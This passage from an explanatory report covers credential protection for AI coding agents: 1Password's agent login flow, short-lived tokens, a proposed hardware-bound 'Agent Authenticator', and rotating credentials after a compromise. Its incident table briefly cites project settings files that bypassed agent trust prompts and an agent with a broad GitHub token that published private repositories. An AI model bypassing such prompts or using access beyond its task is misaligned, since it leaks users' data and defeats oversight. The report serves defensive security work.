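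According to 1Password, its browser extension then fills in the login itself, and only on a page that matches the website saved with it. Claude stops reading the page while this happens. If the login fails, the extension clears the password before Claude resumes reading. Each approval covers one agent session, and the extension deletes its copy of the login when the task ends or after nine hours, whichever comes first.

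This is more convenient than typing the password for the agent, but the user has to be present at the start of each session, so an agent that works overnight can't begin with a new login.

1Password lists "same-user code execution" among the risks it accepts, and an attacker who controls an unsandboxed formatter can run code in just this way. The product therefore protects passwords from the agent and its maker much better than from a malicious program on the same computer. It also can't control what Claude does on a website after logging in.

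On 22 October 2026, 1Password extended the idea to other agents with 1Password for Agents. The company says it is building with companies including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI (1Password, 2026).

### Narrow and short-lived tokens

When a tool must hold a credential, the developer can limit what a thief could do with it by using a token that covers only a few actions or records, expires after a short time, or both.

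OpenAI uses a key with limited permissions for the program that runs an agent's code in a customer's own environment. OpenAI warns that the agent's code can read this key, but the key can only connect that environment to OpenAI. The customer's more powerful key stays elsewhere.

Suppose the laptop's developer uses short-lived, narrow tokens wherever a service offers them. The cloud key, the repository token and the ticket-tracker token now each last an hour, and the tracker token covers only the Checkout project. The two credentials in the old transcripts were one-hour tokens, so they expired long ago. If the ticket with the test-server login belongs to another project, the attacker can't open it. The database still uses an ordinary password.

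A compromised formatter running without any isolation would then find four working credentials instead of seven, and copies of three of them would fail within the hour. This is a large improvement for a measure that leaves the tools unchanged. But an attacker who stays on the laptop can collect each new token as it arrives. The developer's programs also need a way to get new tokens. If they use a refresh token stored in the home folder, the attacker can copy it and keep renewing access from elsewhere.

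### Keys bound to hardware

Many computers contain a security chip that can create a private key and sign with it without releasing the key, so a thief who copies every file on the disk still doesn't have it. Passkeys, the password replacement now common on phones and websites, can store their private keys this way, but a person must confirm each use, so an agent can't use one alone.

*Agent Authenticator* proposes a version for agents. It starts from five incidents in 2025 and 2026 and finds four classes of failure.

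| Failure class | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Readable secrets that work from anywhere | Malicious Nx packages took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines | Keys that can't leave the security chip |
| Safeguards inside the agent | Settings files in a project bypassed trust prompts | A separate program that enforces the limits |
| Excessive scope | An agent with one broad GitHub token published the contents of private repositories | A signed list of permitted services and actions |
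| Missing attribution | Services can't tell an agent's actions from its user's | A signed record of every action |

In this design, the separate program, called the authenticator, keeps a different key for each agent and service. The user first signs a mandate with a passkey. The mandate states which services the agent may use, what it may do there, when the permission ends and which actions need fresh approval.

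When the agent requests access to a service, the service sends a random value to sign. The software that runs the agent tells the authenticator which service the agent is connected to, so the model can't name a false destination. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs the value. The service checks the signature and issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key, so someone who copies only the token can't use it. For a risky action, such as publishing a package, the user gets a description of that one action on their phone and has to approve it.

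The design addresses malicious code that runs under the user's own account, which can't copy the keys but can ask the authenticator to sign. The authenticator is supposed to refuse programs that don't descend from a process it launched. This check would probably not stop a compromised local tool, because the agent's application starts the tool, so the tool does descend from such a process. The mandate and the approvals on the phone would have to limit the damage.

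No full version of the design exists yet, so nobody has tested it. According to the paper, the design would have blocked three of the five incidents and contained the other two, but that judgment comes from reading the incident reports. The paper's security argument is informal, and it includes no measurements of speed or ease of use. Many of the parts already exist as standards, including passkeys and tokens tied to a key. Services would still have to accept the new signatures, and users might start approving requests without reading them, which the paper acknowledges.

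If the cloud provider, the code repository and the tracker all accepted such keys, the database password would be the only credential that the unsandboxed formatter on the laptop could copy and use elsewhere. The formatter might still be able to act through the other three connections, within the permissions each one has.

### After a compromise

Once the developer learns that the formatter was malicious, they should replace every credential it could reach, even though it had none of its own. On the unprotected laptop, that means all seven. The test-server login is the easiest to miss because it was never on the laptop.

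The earlier measures shorten this list. If the formatter ran in its own container with only the project folder, the developer has to check that folder for secrets and may have nothing to replace. If the compromised tool was the ticket-tracker connector and a broker held its token, the attacker couldn't have copied the token. The developer would still need to check the tracker's log for what the connector did, and replace any credential in the tickets it could open.

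Replacing an exposed credential works only if the developer also cancels the old one, because many services let old and new keys work at the same time. Before saving new credentials, the developer should stop the malicious tool and switch to another computer, because a tool still running on the laptop can take any new credentials saved there.

Deleting the file that held a credential doesn't stop the attacker's copy from working. A developer who deletes old transcripts before reading them may also be unable to tell which credentials they contained.

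People often don't cancel leaked credentials. Of the credentials from 2022 that GitGuardian retested, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% still worked a year later. GitGuardian can't tell why each owner left a credential active. Some probably never learned of the leak, while others may have been afraid of breaking a program that depended on the credential.

That fear is often justified, because a shared database password may be in use by programs that nobody has listed, and cancelling it can stop them all at once. Kenney and colleagues recommend recording in advance who owns each connection, what it can access, when its credential expires and how to replace it. This work is dull, and a small team may not want to spend time on it before anything has gone wrong.

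Brokers make credentials easier to replace because they keep each one in one place instead of in every tool's settings, but they can keep using an old value for a while. In Docker's gateway, an existing connection keeps the old key until the user restarts the sandbox or the service behind it. A developer who cancels the old key without restarting may think the new one is faulty. The opposite case, in which a system keeps accepting a credential after its owner has revoked it, is more dangerous, and Hou and colleagues list it among MCP's risks.

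Short-lived tokens avoid much of this because they expire even if the owner never learns of the theft. For example, a one-hour token leaked in 2022 would have stopped working within an hour.
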